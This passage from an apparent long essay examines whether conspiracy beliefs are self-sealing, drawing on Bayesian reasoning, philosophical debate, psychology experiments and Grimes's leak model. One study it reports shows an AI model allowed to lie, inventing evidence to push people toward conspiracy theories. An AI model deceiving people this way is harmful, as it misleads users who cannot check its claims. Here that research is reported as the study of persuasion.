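The formula uses the probability that the inquiry is honest *if the agency is guilty*, which may be lower than 60 per cent because a guilty agency has a reason to interfere. If Martin could show that the agency had picked the inquiry's members, he might reasonably put it at 20 per cent, and his belief would then fall only from 90 to 88 per cent. Steve Clarke (2026), a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, has asked in a conference talk what separates appeals to a cover-up from the ordinary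 auxiliary hypotheses of science. One possible answer is that a guilty agency is more likely than an innocent one to have interfered with its inquiry, whereas a telescope is no more likely to have a faulty lens because an astronomer's theory is true.

Blaming the inquiry becomes less reasonable each time another one finds nothing. If a second inquiry, run by different people and just as likely to be honest, also finds nothing, Martin's confidence that the agency is guilty should fall from 78 to 59 per cent. A third should lower it to 37, a fourth to 19 and a fifth to 8. These figures assume that one inquiry's dishonesty tells him nothing about the next. If the same minister appointed and controlled all five, they amount to one inquiry, and Martin may stay at 78. Most cases lie in between. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a guilty agency controls all five inquiries, and that otherwise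 they are independent. Martin should then end at about 35 per cent. It is therefore reasonable for him to ask who appointed each inquiry, because the answer makes a large difference.

### Glorious and desperate rescues

Astronomers in the early nineteenth century knew that Uranus did not move quite as Newton's theory of gravitation predicted. In 1845 two mathematicians, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams, questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets rather than the theory, and calculated that an eighth would account for the irregularities. Observers found Neptune a year later. Strevens calls this a "glorious" rescue of the theory. In a "desperate" rescue, researchers keep the theory by rejecting an assumption that deserved more trust.

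Poth and Dolega (2022), in *Bayesian Belief Protection*, apply the distinction between glorious and desperate rescues to conspiracy theories. The belief that there was a plot behind the Watergate break-in conflicted with the administration's denials, assuming the administration was telling the truth. Believers could rescue the belief by dropping that assumption, and the tapes later confirmed that this was right. Poth and Dolega count this rescue as glorious. Their example of a likely desperate rescue concerns the accusation that Bill Gates planned the Covid-19 pandemic to implant microchips through vaccines. When a photograph showed Gates receiving the vaccine, a believer could reply that he had bribed the nurse to inject salt water.

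On their account, such cases depend on how probable the accusation was, relative to the assumption, before the contrary evidence appeared, and those probabilities should reflect each one's track record. Newton's theory had an excellent record when Uranus was found to deviate from its predicted orbit. Health workers have a good record of injecting what they say they are injecting, and the microchip story has no such record. Someone might think the story as likely as not, but be 99 per cent sure that a photographed injection would be real. If a guilty Gates would never accept the real vaccine, a photograph of him being injected should lower this person's belief in the story to 1 per cent.

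Poth and Dolega don't think resisting contrary evidence is irrational in itself, and they see the same process in science and in ordinary life. Gershman agrees, and cites an experiment in which four-year-olds watched a cause that worked only some of the time and inferred that something hidden was blocking it. A strong belief can survive contrary evidence without wishful thinking, though Gershman adds that the same way of reasoning can lead people to preposterous beliefs.

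The names "glorious" and "desperate" are of limited use while the outcome is still unknown. Le Verrier tried his method again on Mercury, whose orbit also departed from Newton's theory, and proposed another undiscovered planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and he died convinced that it existed. But Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's theory, which passed the eclipse test, accounted for Mercury's orbit without it. Le Verrier had relied on the same theory and had the same good reasons for both rescues, so a rescue can be reasonable and still be wrong. Astronomers could at least check both, because his calculations gave them somewhere to look.

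Poth and Dolega admit that many glorious rescues may once have looked desperate, and that the difference often becomes clear only with time. Their account doesn't settle, for example, whether it is desperate to believe that the CIA was involved in the spread of crack cocaine in American cities in the 1980s. But it does imply that an accusation is unreasonable if it has never had much support and needs a new assumption each time somebody checks it.

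### Certainty and irrelevance

Martin's belief falls, however slowly, as long as he thinks there is some chance that the inquiry is honest. Napolitano asks whether anyone can reasonably hold a belief that no evidence could lower. She finds that the probability rules allow this only if the person is certain of the belief or the evidence is irrelevant to it.

If Martin were 100 per cent sure, Bayes' rule would leave him at 100 per cent whatever he saw. But nobody can reasonably be that sure of a secret event, and even if he could, his certainty alone would make the belief immune to evidence, with no need for a cover-up. The belief would also be immune if every piece of evidence were irrelevant, meaning equally likely whether the belief was true or false (a likelihood ratio of 1). Napolitano thinks an accusation can achieve this only by being too vague to predict anything.

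She illustrates this with two versions of the claim that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job. In the vague version, some people were behind the attacks and are hiding the truth. If investigators find no explosives, the investigators may be lying, or the plotters may have used some other method. In the specific version, government officials had nano-thermite, a substance that burns hot enough to cut steel, planted in the beams of the Twin Towers. Evidence can count against this version. If it were true, searchers would probably have found a good deal of residue, and they didn't. Cutting the beams would also have taken an enormous amount of thermite, which somebody would have had to carry in unnoticed. A believer can adjust the specific version after each failure, but then the believer is explaining away the evidence one piece at a time rather than learning from it.

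Napolitano considers the remaining, vague version barely an explanation. She doubts that anything could support it except disbelief in the official account, and that disbelief by itself is no reason to believe in a plot.

Her conclusion is right, but the vague version is more vulnerable to evidence than she allows. It fits any finding, but ruling out specific versions of it still lowers its probability. Suppose someone gives it a probability of 10 per cent, spread evenly over five ways in which insiders might have done it, and investigators rule out four of them. The probability should then fall to about 2 per cent. To keep it at 10, the believer has to assume perfect secrecy as well.

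Keeley also objects that conspirators can read an accusation and change their behavior so that its predictions fail. Napolitano replies that if they could spoil every prediction, it would be sensible to suspend judgment, since nobody would have grounds for believing the accusation either. Conspirators also can't change what they have already done. Martin's agency can rehearse its staff before the next interview, but it can't go back and stop the doctors from posting their reports.

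Napolitano also considers Anna, who believes that vaccines cause autism and that drug companies are hiding it. If Anna already had independent reasons to distrust doctors, scientists and newspapers, she may reasonably ignore what they say about vaccines. But Napolitano calls it irrational for Anna to distrust a source only after hearing its testimony, because she assumes that anyone who says such things must be in on the plot.

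The blame-sharing example shows that this is slightly too strict. Martin also came to distrust the inquiry because of what it reported, and the rules allowed this because his belief in the accusation fell at the same time. Napolitano herself says that unexpected testimony should lower Anna's confidence at least a little. If Anna distrusts each new witness without becoming any less confident in her accusation, she makes the same mistake Martin would make by staying at 90.

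### How long can a rescue go on?

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos offered a way to judge a theory that has been repeatedly defended against contrary evidence. He described scientific theories as having a hard core of central claims surrounded by a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses, which scientists routinely change when a prediction fails. These changes are healthy as long as they lead to new predictions and some of those come true. When the changes only explain away the latest contrary evidence, Lakatos called the research programme degenerating.

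In 2002 Clarke argued that many conspiracy theories follow the second pattern. He later noted that the theory of a controlled demolition in New York sometimes survives differently, because its supporters concentrate on gaps in the official account and never develop the theory far enough to predict anything.

Critics such as Harris objected that Lakatos never said how far a programme must degenerate before people should give it up. They are right, and this matters in borderline cases. Napolitano answers that it doesn't matter in the cases she discusses, because a belief that its holder would keep no matter what happened must be past that threshold, wherever it lies.

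Keeley raises a different problem, the number of people the believer has to distrust. In 1995 a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people, and juries convicted Timothy McVeigh and Terry Nichols. According to a rival story, agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms had been watching the bombers in the hope of a dramatic arrest, lost them, and then hid their failure. Keeley grants that this is not absurd, because the bureau had bungled a raid at Waco, Texas, in 1993 and needed a success.

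At first the story requires only a few agents and their superiors to keep quiet. But the FBI investigated and reported nothing of the kind, so the FBI must be hiding it too. Reporters would have been eager to publish it and didn't, so some of them must be involved.

Keeley worries that this distrust undermines everything else the believer knows. Few people have checked for themselves that the platypus is a mammal or that gold is an element. Most rely on scientists, journalists and public bodies to check things and to catch one another's mistakes, so a person who thinks all of these are corrupt has lost the grounds for most of their beliefs. The distrust also weakens the accusation itself. The Oklahoma story drew on early news reports that the bureau had received a warning, but if the press would hide the plot, its reports are poor evidence for it.

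Keeley gives no figure for how much distrust is too much. He suggests following a theory over the years until people broadly agree that it takes "more skepticism than we can stomach". Since people differ in how much skepticism they can accept, this works better for a community than for Martin, who still accepts as much as his theory requires.

### Hagen's three senses of "self-sealing"

Kurtis Hagen, who objected to Boudry's argument from rival theories, thinks this whole line of criticism relies on an ambiguity. He finds three things critics might mean when they call conspiracy theories self-sealing.

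Critics who call conspiracy theories unfalsifiable may mean that believers resist contrary evidence to some degree. This is true, but scientists do it too, and the Duhem-Quine thesis explains why they are often right to. Critics may instead mean that a believer could always invent a reason to reject any evidence, but that is true of every theory, so it is no special fault of conspiracy theories. Or they may mean that believers actually reject all contrary evidence, however large a plot they have to imagine. Hagen agrees that this would be irrational, because it would ignore how improbable the story was becoming.

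Hagen objects that critics need the last meaning to condemn conspiracy theories, but have evidence only for the harmless meanings. Napolitano relies mainly on the familiar experience of arguing with a conspiracy theorist who won't change their mind. Hagen replies that the conspiracy theorist finds the argument just as frustrating, and that people who defend an official account can be equally stubborn. He also points to experiments in which believers changed their minds when given good evidence.

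Hagen adds that believers often have reasons for alleging a cover-up. People who doubt the official account of Kennedy's death can point out that James Humes, the doctor who led the autopsy, burned the first draft of his notes in his fireplace. An FBI agent, James Hosty, flushed a note from Oswald down a toilet on his superior's orders. In the 1990s the whistleblower Frederic Whitehurst exposed misconduct in the FBI's crime laboratory. These facts are evidence about auxiliary hypotheses, such as the assumption that the records are complete, though they don't show who shot Kennedy. A person who knows them may reasonably assign those hypotheses a lower probability than somebody who doesn't.

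Hagen concludes that any fault lies with particular people who hold particular theories, and that finding it requires looking at the details. Much of this is compatible with Napolitano's view, since she too locates the fault in how a person holds a belief. They disagree about how common the fault is. Napolitano thinks it explains why outlandish theories survive, though she says only research could confirm this. Hagen thinks it is rare, but offers little more than his impression as support.

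### One at a time, or as a class?

Hagen's position is called particularism. Its opponents, called generalists, think people can assess the rationality of conspiracy theories as a class. Much of the dispute has been about how to define "conspiracy theory". Boudry and Napolitano (2023) proposed abandoning the distinction because either side can make its position true by choosing its definition. If every explanation that involves a conspiracy is a conspiracy theory, then the accepted account of Watergate is one, and some conspiracy theories are reasonable to believe. If only the irrational explanations count, then all conspiracy theories are irrational.

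Dentith and Tsapos (2024) reply in *Why We Should Talk about Generalism and Particularism* that particularists have argued for the broad definition, not simply picked it. Someone trying to find out what, if anything, is wrong with these beliefs shouldn't start by assuming that something is.

Noordhof (2025), in *Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories*, avoids the quarrel by making a claim about only some of them. He lists four features, and thinks that a theory with any of them is wrong to believe unless there is enough evidence to outweigh it:

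- it contradicts an official account that relevant experts support;
- it contradicts most of the experts who reached their views independently;
- its supporters adjust it to absorb contrary evidence and never ask what else the adjustment implies;
- it explains events by guessing at people's motives, with little to limit the guesses.

Explaining away evidence by guessing at people's motives resembles gossip. Friends can always find a motive that would explain what an absent acquaintance did, but most of them know not to be sure of it. Guesses about the motives of strangers in an intelligence agency deserve even more caution.

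Noordhof limits the claim in several ways. The first feature doesn't count in a country whose government controls what experts may say. A patient who hears a false story from a trusted doctor has done nothing wrong by believing it. A suspicious-looking accusation can also be wrong to believe and still be true, so a person can give it some probability, or help investigate it, without believing it. That makes his view easier to reconcile with Watergate. In September 1972 a careful person might not have believed that the White House was involved, but the reporters only had to think the possibility worth investigating. Noordhof's claim that even competent conspiracies eventually come to light is weaker, since nobody can count the ones that haven't.

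The second argument from 2025, in Thorpe and Kallestrup's *Genuine Generalism*, goes back to definitions. They agree that the dispute has so far been merely verbal, and try to work out what people ordinarily mean by "conspiracy theory". They answer that it means a theory undermined by the testimony of people who are better placed to know. If that is right, generalism is true, because such testimony counts against every conspiracy theory. Harris (2022), in *Some problems with particularism*, had already defended a definition based on conflict with authorities.

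Definitions like these only work if people can tell who the authorities are. *Contrarianism, conspiracy theories, and epistemic forgeries* (2025) argues that people can deliberately fake the appearance of an official source, and that such forgeries mislead experts as well as the public. Readers should therefore judge official explanations one at a time too. That is fair, but on most subjects, someone with no particular reason to suspect a forgery still does better to trust the people who have studied the subject.

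Hagen objects to presumptions of any kind because strong ones are unfair to theories that deserve better and weak ones stop mattering as soon as somebody offers evidence. Speakers at the Australasian Association of Philosophy's conference, AAP (2026), similarly complained that generalism is much weaker than it sounds if it means only initial doubt.

The second half of Hagen's objection is mistaken. As with the athlete's positive drug test, the starting probability still affects the conclusion after the evidence comes in, until there is enough evidence to make its effect negligible.

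Hagen's better argument is that every theory belongs to many classes. Martin's accusation is a conspiracy theory, a claim about a drug regulator and a claim about missing paperwork, and the share of true claims may be very different in each class. A presumption drawn from the wrong class could be badly misleading, so the choice of class needs as much defence as the evidence.

### Tests that both sides can accept

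Both sides could question Martin in much the same way, starting with why he thinks somebody emptied the files and whether he would have thought so if the auditor had found what Martin expected. Hagen says that believers often have reasons that don't depend on the missing evidence, and Napolitano lets Anna distrust a source if her reasons are independent of the plot. Martin could point to a history of lost records at the agency or the dismissal of an archivist, but not merely to the auditor's failure to find anything.

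They could then ask what else should be true if the files were emptied. Noordhof takes this test from Lakatos. Hagen also thinks it can be useful to ask whether a theory is progressing or degenerating, though he warns that the answer is often disputable. Hospitals keep copies of what they send, so if the files were emptied, the hospitals' records should contain more death reports than the agency's. Ines can compare the two numbers. If they match, Martin may suggest that the hospitals altered their records as well, but he should be less confident than before and able to say by how much.

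It would also help to list everyone who must be lying. The list began with a few officials and now includes the director, the staff who spoke to the journalist and several hospitals. Hagen and Keeley would both ask whether it is still believable that all of them are lying, and whether any of Martin's own evidence came from one of them.

The two sides would still disagree about a suspicious-looking accusation that nobody has checked. The philosopher M Dentith would investigate more promising accusations first and not judge this one until its turn came. Noordhof would add that nobody should believe it in the meantime. The difference shrinks for anyone who thinks in probabilities. A 3 per cent chance that Martin's accusation is true is too low to believe it, but high enough to justify comparing the records, because thousands of people may be taking the drug.

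## Do believers in conspiracy theories really reject all evidence?

Napolitano thinks that outlandish accusations survive because their believers let nothing count as evidence against them, but Hagen thinks that few believers do this. Neither had much data. Psychologists have collected some, first by asking people which theories they accept, and more recently by giving believers contrary evidence and measuring how they respond.

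### Dead and alive

The best-known study of this kind, *Dead and Alive* (Wood, Douglas and Sutton, 2012), examined belief in contradictory conspiracy theories. The researchers asked 137 psychology students at a British university to rate their agreement with various theories from 1 to 7, including several about Princess Diana, who died in a car crash in 1997. Students who agreed more that she had faked her death also tended to agree more that business enemies of her companion's family had killed her. The correlation was 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between belief in the faked death and belief in a murder by a rogue cell of British intelligence was 0.15, which could easily be due to chance.

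The second study took place a few weeks after American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011. Another 102 students rated two theories, that he was still alive and that he had already been dead when the raid took place. The ratings again rose together, with a correlation of 0.21. The students also rated whether the US government was hiding something about the raid, and the link between the two theories disappeared once the researchers accounted for that answer. (They didn't run this test on the Diana theories.) They concluded that distrust of the authorities links such beliefs, and that thinking bin Laden is alive is "apparently no obstacle to believing that he has been dead for years".

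Other scholars and journalists spread the finding widely, and Sunstein cited it in newspaper articles as evidence of how believers think. Hagen (2018), in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Belief Systems*, objects that the study never identified anyone who believed both theories. Average agreement with the faked-death theory was only 1.52 out of 7, so a student who circled 2 scored above average but still disagreed with the theory. In the bin Laden study, the students rated how far they agreed with each theory and also how plausible, convincing, coherent and worth considering it was, and two rival theories can both be worth considering.

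Hagen quotes an example from the philosopher Lee Basham. A man who has lost his keys thinks they may well be in the front door, and may equally well be in the kitchen. He would give both places a high rating in a survey, but he doesn't believe his keys are in both at once.

A person who doubts an official account can, without contradiction, give higher probabilities to two incompatible alternatives, because there is more probability to divide between them. Suppose Tom is 96 per cent sure that Princess Diana died in an accident, and gives 2 per cent each to murder and a faked death. Martin trusts the official inquiries less, and gives the accident 40 per cent, murder 40 and a faked death 20. Martin rates both rival theories higher than Tom does, and his figures still add up to 100.

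In four studies reported in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of the correlation between beliefs in contradictory theories. They asked 7,641 people in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States to rate 28 pairs of contradictory theories and to say whether they accepted the official account of each event. The original result held up, with an overall correlation of 0.40. The correlation was 0.43 among people who accepted the official account and −0.13 among those who rejected it. Among the rejecters, it was −0.25 for pairs in which one theory said that somebody was dead and the other that the person was alive. Most of the original pattern therefore comes from people who accept the official account, for example that Diana died in an accident, and disagree with both alternatives.

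The correlation among the rejecters was not negative on every subject. In the Dutch study, among people who rejected the official account of climate change, those who agreed more that humans don't cause it also agreed more that it doesn't exist (a correlation of 0.33), though on average they neither agreed nor disagreed that it doesn't exist. A few participants accepted contradictory theories. For some events hardly anyone rejected the official account (only 29 people for Elvis Presley's death), so the figures for those events are imprecise. But the studies give no reason to think that believers in general accept contradictions.

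### Explaining away a surprise

None of these participants faced a fact that contradicted what they thought. Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado (2024), in *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data*, tested how people respond to such a fact, using a scenario from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants read a psychologist's sketch of a high-school pupil, based on tests of uncertain validity. It described him as intelligent and orderly but with little sympathy for other people. Participants guessed what he had gone on to study, then learned that he was training to teach handicapped children. The researchers asked them to explain this.

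Only 8 per cent said that the sketch might have been wrong, although the instructions had practically encouraged this. Three quarters added something new, such as that he had had trouble growing up and wanted to help others. In a scenario about physical events, 60 per cent doubted the original report and 35 per cent added an explanation. Across all three scenarios, the 119 participants doubted the report in 37 per cent of their answers and added an explanation, or auxiliary hypothesis, in 52 per cent. These figures are approximate, because the published counts for two of the scenarios don't match the number of participants.

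In a second experiment, 29 people were told that some sources were much more reliable than others. Participants invented a new explanation in 27 per cent of cases overall, and in 38 per cent of cases where a reliable source contradicted an earlier, unreliable one, although they could have dismissed the earlier report. The difference in reliability had no clear effect, but with so few participants the experiment could easily have missed one.

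Martin did much the same when he said the agency had emptied its files. He kept both the accusation and the clean audit, and thought of a story that connected them. People with no conspiracy beliefs do this too, often sensibly, since an unsympathetic pupil can grow up to be a teacher. But the experiment recorded which explanations people gave, not how much confidence they lost in the original report, which is what matters for Martin.

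### Arguing with an AI model

Believers may also keep their beliefs because nobody has given them a good answer. They often know far more about their theory than the person arguing with them, and two people can hold the same theory for different reasons. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, used a large language model, a program that replies to text with text, to answer each believer individually.

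Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The model then argued against the theory in three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes, and participants rated their belief again. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic.

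In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. After the conversation, 27 per cent of the first treatment group rated their theory below 50, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The researchers contacted the first group again after ten days and two months and found no significant return towards the old belief. Among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview, belief fell less, but still by about 6 points.

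The paper later needed a correction. According to a notice by Phelan for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, whose journal *Science* published it, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. They still report a fall of about 20 per cent that lasted two months, but the detailed figures above predate the correction.

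The same researchers then tried to find out why the conversations worked. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), they ran two experiments with 2,193 American believers, changing one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their mind | 9.1 |
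| The researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI informs and doesn't try to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI's replies are half as long | 13.8 |
| The AI persuades without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One message from the AI, with no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something unrelated | 1.4 |

Only the version without evidence did clearly worse. The model's messages in that version still described the theory as false, but they relied on stories and feelings, such as a request to think of the victims of the 11 September attacks. Most people whose belief fell said that facts and logic had persuaded them. The experiments could miss modest effects, since the first could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points between versions. The version without evidence also lacked sources and precise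 claims, so it is unclear which of the three matters most. Still, a short, cold message full of relevant facts seems to produce most of the reduction in belief.

Belief fell about as much as a reasonable person's might after one decent piece of contrary evidence. In the standard conversation of the first experiment, the average rating fell from 80.5 to 69.6. For one person with those two ratings, the odds would drop from about 4.1 to 2.3, which implies a likelihood ratio of a little over one half for the conversation. The clean audit had roughly the same ratio for someone with little faith in auditors. In the second experiment, the ratio was slightly under one half.

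### Does it depend on the source or the subject?

Chatbot conversations don't seem to reduce conspiracy beliefs just because people defer to a machine they think is neutral. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed even though people know they are AI.

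In the 2024 experiments, the conversations had more effect on people who had more trust in AI and institutions. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people who had reason to think the model was politically biased rated it as less persuasive. Bayes' rule would predict this, because testimony from a source that may be biased has a likelihood ratio closer to 1. But in the pooled data in *Just the Facts*, people with fairly low trust in AI still lowered their belief by about 11 points more than the control group.

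The effect also extends to beliefs held for political reasons or out of prejudice. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed there had been fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Conversations tailored to their evidence and those tailored to their values both reduced the belief, with no significant difference between the two. The participants who had been most certain changed most, though they also had the most room to change. In *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, Rand reports a similar effect among 1,224 American adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

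A new accusation is harder to argue with because few facts are available yet. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) had people talk with a language model within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and of the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both cases, belief in a plot fell by about 7 points compared with the control group. After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on facts. It more often stressed how little anyone knew and asked people what evidence would support or challenge their suspicions. Belief in a plot fell without any detectable rise in trust in the official explanation.

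The later effects were mixed. Two months after the first attack on Trump, police arrested a second gunman. People who had talked to the model about the first attack were then less likely to think that the truth would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked 872 returning participants about a later shooting at a church in Michigan. Those who had argued with the model were no less likely than the others to suspect a plot there, although they scored about 3 points lower on conspiracy beliefs in general.

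### People can be talked into a theory too

These results show that many believers respond to arguments, but not that they can tell good arguments from bad ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told an AI model to argue for or against it and allowed the model to lie. In the first of four experiments, with 1,092 people, belief fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

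One participant started out 49 per cent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That confidence rose to 99 per cent after a conversation in which the model invented evidence, then fell to 10 per cent after a second conversation corrected the false claims. On average, too, the corrections left belief lower than it had been at the start. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, its arguments for a conspiracy theory raised belief by just 4.6 points, while its arguments against one lowered belief by 11.

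Accepting invented evidence can be rational, since people who can't check a claim have to judge it by how plausible it sounds and where it comes from. But because people do accept invented evidence, a change of mind in these experiments is a poor sign of good judgment. If Martin heard a persuasive defender of the agency, he might give up a true accusation as readily as a false one.

### How common is total resistance?

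The averages hide large differences between people. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, excluding the version without evidence, 474 of the 1,058 people whose explanations the researchers analysed (45 per cent) didn't lower their rating at all, though a few of them praised some of the AI's arguments. The other 55 per cent lowered theirs, some by a lot.

A belief that doesn't change after one short conversation is not necessarily self-insulated in Napolitano's sense. The believer may have heard the arguments before and already allowed for them, or may have got a poor reply. The 45 per cent whose ratings didn't change are therefore a rough upper limit on total resistance in this sample, and the true share is probably much smaller. Some people whose ratings did change may only have been polite or careless with the slider, but the control group's ratings barely changed, so this can't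 explain most of the changes.

Partial resistance is typical. Of the people who began above 50, only 17 per cent in the first experiment and 23 per cent in the second ended below it after the standard conversation, so about four in five stayed at 50 or above. None of the experiments worked out how much a reasonable person would have moved, so they don't show whether these people should have moved further. Someone who starts at 95 per cent and meets evidence with a likelihood ratio of one half should still be at about 90 per cent.

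On the evidence so far, Hagen is right that it is a mistake to treat believers as people whom evidence can't reach. His impression that total refusal is rare has some support too, but with an important gap. The participants were people who take paid surveys online, and the researchers accept that the most committed believers may be missing. A man who has spent ten years on a theory, and whose friends all share it, may not sign up. (People who said that most of their friends agreed with them did still move.)

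The experiments also barely test the process that makes a belief self-sealing. Martin's belief became self-sealing over months, as he claimed a larger cover-up each time somebody failed to find the reports. A closer test would ask believers in advance what evidence would lower their confidence, provide that evidence, and see whether their confidence fell. It would have to repeat this several times, because someone whose confidence drops a few points after the first inquiry that finds no wrongdoing may be unmoved by the fifth.

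Finally, the researchers counted a fall in belief as a success because nearly all of the theories were false. In September 1972, a model with access to the news could have cited the president's denial and the Justice Department's statement to anyone who correctly suspected the White House of involvement in the Watergate break-in. That would probably have lowered their belief, which would have counted as a success in an experiment like these.

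## How long can institutions keep misconduct secret?

People who suspected the White House in September 1972 waited just under two years for the tapes that proved them right. In the Tuskegee study, US government doctors left men untreated, and it took forty years for the men to learn this. When Tom judged the health agency, he had to guess how long a guilty institution could hide what it had done. David Robert Grimes, a physicist then at Oxford, has tried to calculate how long such secrets can last.

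### Grimes's formula

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that everyone in a conspiracy means to keep it secret, but that each person has a small chance, p, of giving it away in any one year, on purpose or by accident. He also assumes a single leak is enough to expose it. He leaves out discovery by outsiders, which could only make exposure more likely.

If two people know the secret, the chance that both keep it for a year is (1 − p)². For N people it is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes uses this as the average number of leaks per year. When rare events happen at random and x of them are expected on average, the chance that none happens is exp(−x), which means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −x. This gives:

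chance of exposure within t years = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

N stays constant here, which suits a secret that needs constant upkeep, because newcomers have to replace the people who leave.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out. He assumed each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, then solved the formula for p.

| Case | People counted | Years hidden | Yearly chance that one person leaks |
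|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the National Security Agency's collection of internet data | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee syphilis study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

These figures follow from the formula. To be generous to conspirators, Grimes counted far more people than can have known each secret, which makes each person look more discreet, and then used the lowest of the three results.

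With 1,000 people and a p of 4 in a million, the chance of a leak in any one year is about 0.004, which gives an average of 0.1 leaks over 25 years. The chance of no leak in that time is exp(−0.1), or about 0.905, so the secret has a 9.5 per cent chance of coming out. The next table also shows how Tom's belief would change if no leak occurred and he began at 10 per cent, assuming that an innocent institution has nothing to leak.

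| People who know | Years | Chance of exposure | Tom's belief if nothing comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 25 | 62% | 4% |
| 411,000 | 3.7 | 95% | 0.55% |

The last row is Grimes's estimate for a faked Moon landing, since NASA's workforce peaked at 411,000 in 1965. He made similar estimates for the accusations that climate change is a hoax, that health bodies are hiding the dangers of vaccines, and that drug companies are suppressing a cure for cancer.

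Grimes writes in his summary that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable". In the paper, this means that their chance of exposure passes 5 per cent, but newspapers took it to mean that they soon come out. Grimes calculates that a secret reaches the 5 per cent threshold after 5 years if about 2,500 people share it, after 10 years if 1,257 do and after 25 years if 502 do. A secret shared by 1,000 people reaches it after about 13 years and, on the same figures, would take more than 170 years to reach an even chance of exposure. His formula therefore doesn't support his claim to the press, reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Can mathematics help solve conspiracy theory debates?*, that "any conspiracy with over a few hundred people rapidly collapses".

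### Mistakes in the mathematics

Three days after the paper appeared, a reader pointed out an error on the journal's website, in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016). Grimes had also considered groups that shrink as members die or are removed. For a group of 5,000 that halves every ten years, his graph showed the chance of exposure rising to 12 per cent after 14 years and then falling. But the graph was supposed to show the chance that the secret had come out by a given date, which can't fall, because a secret that has come out can't become secret again.

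The mistake was to use the group's final size in a formula that needs a constant size, as though the group of 5,000 had been much smaller all along. The formula in *Correction* (Grimes, 2016), published that March, adds up the risk year by year as the group shrinks. In the example, the chance of exposure then climbs to about 30 per cent and levels off. The correction also revised the claim that a one-off plot passes the 5 per cent threshold with about 650 participants. The new figure is 1,328 within ten years.

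The main results assumed a group of constant size, so they did not change. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, told the critics that the error had made exposure look less likely than it was. Martin Robbins, a science writer, answered that without the faulty part, little remained except a textbook formula and three examples, one of which gave a leak rate more than fifty times those of the others.

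The correction left another flaw in place. The formula uses the chance of at least one leak in a year as if it were the expected number of leaks. The two are nearly equal for a few thousand people, but the chance can't exceed 1, whereas half a million people might produce two or three leaks a year. The formula therefore gives at least three years for a 95 per cent chance of exposure, however many people are involved, which is why Grimes's figures for the largest plots are all between 3.1 and 3.7 years. If the 411,000 people at NASA leaked independently at his rate, the chance of exposure would reach 95 per cent in under two years.

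The estimate also depends on the unit of time used in the calculation. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) worked in weeks and calculated that a plot involving the 886,640 employees of 14 drug companies would have a 95 per cent chance of exposure within 45 weeks. Working in years, with the same number of people and the same yearly chance of leaking, gives about three years. The shorter figure is closer to the truth. This flaw hardly affects the first two rows of Tom's table, and correcting it would make the largest conspiracies even less likely to last.

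### How many people would have to know?

Grimes assumes that all 411,000 people at NASA would have known about a faked landing, including the cleaners and the accountants. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, thinks that perhaps a few hundred could have revealed it. Ryan Ross, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, shows in *Can You Keep a Secret?* how much this number matters. According to Ross, a plot of 100 people would take about 7,327 years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure by Grimes's method, and would have only a 4 per cent chance of exposure within a century. Some accusations about Kennedy's assassination require no more than 100 people, so the method can't rule them out.

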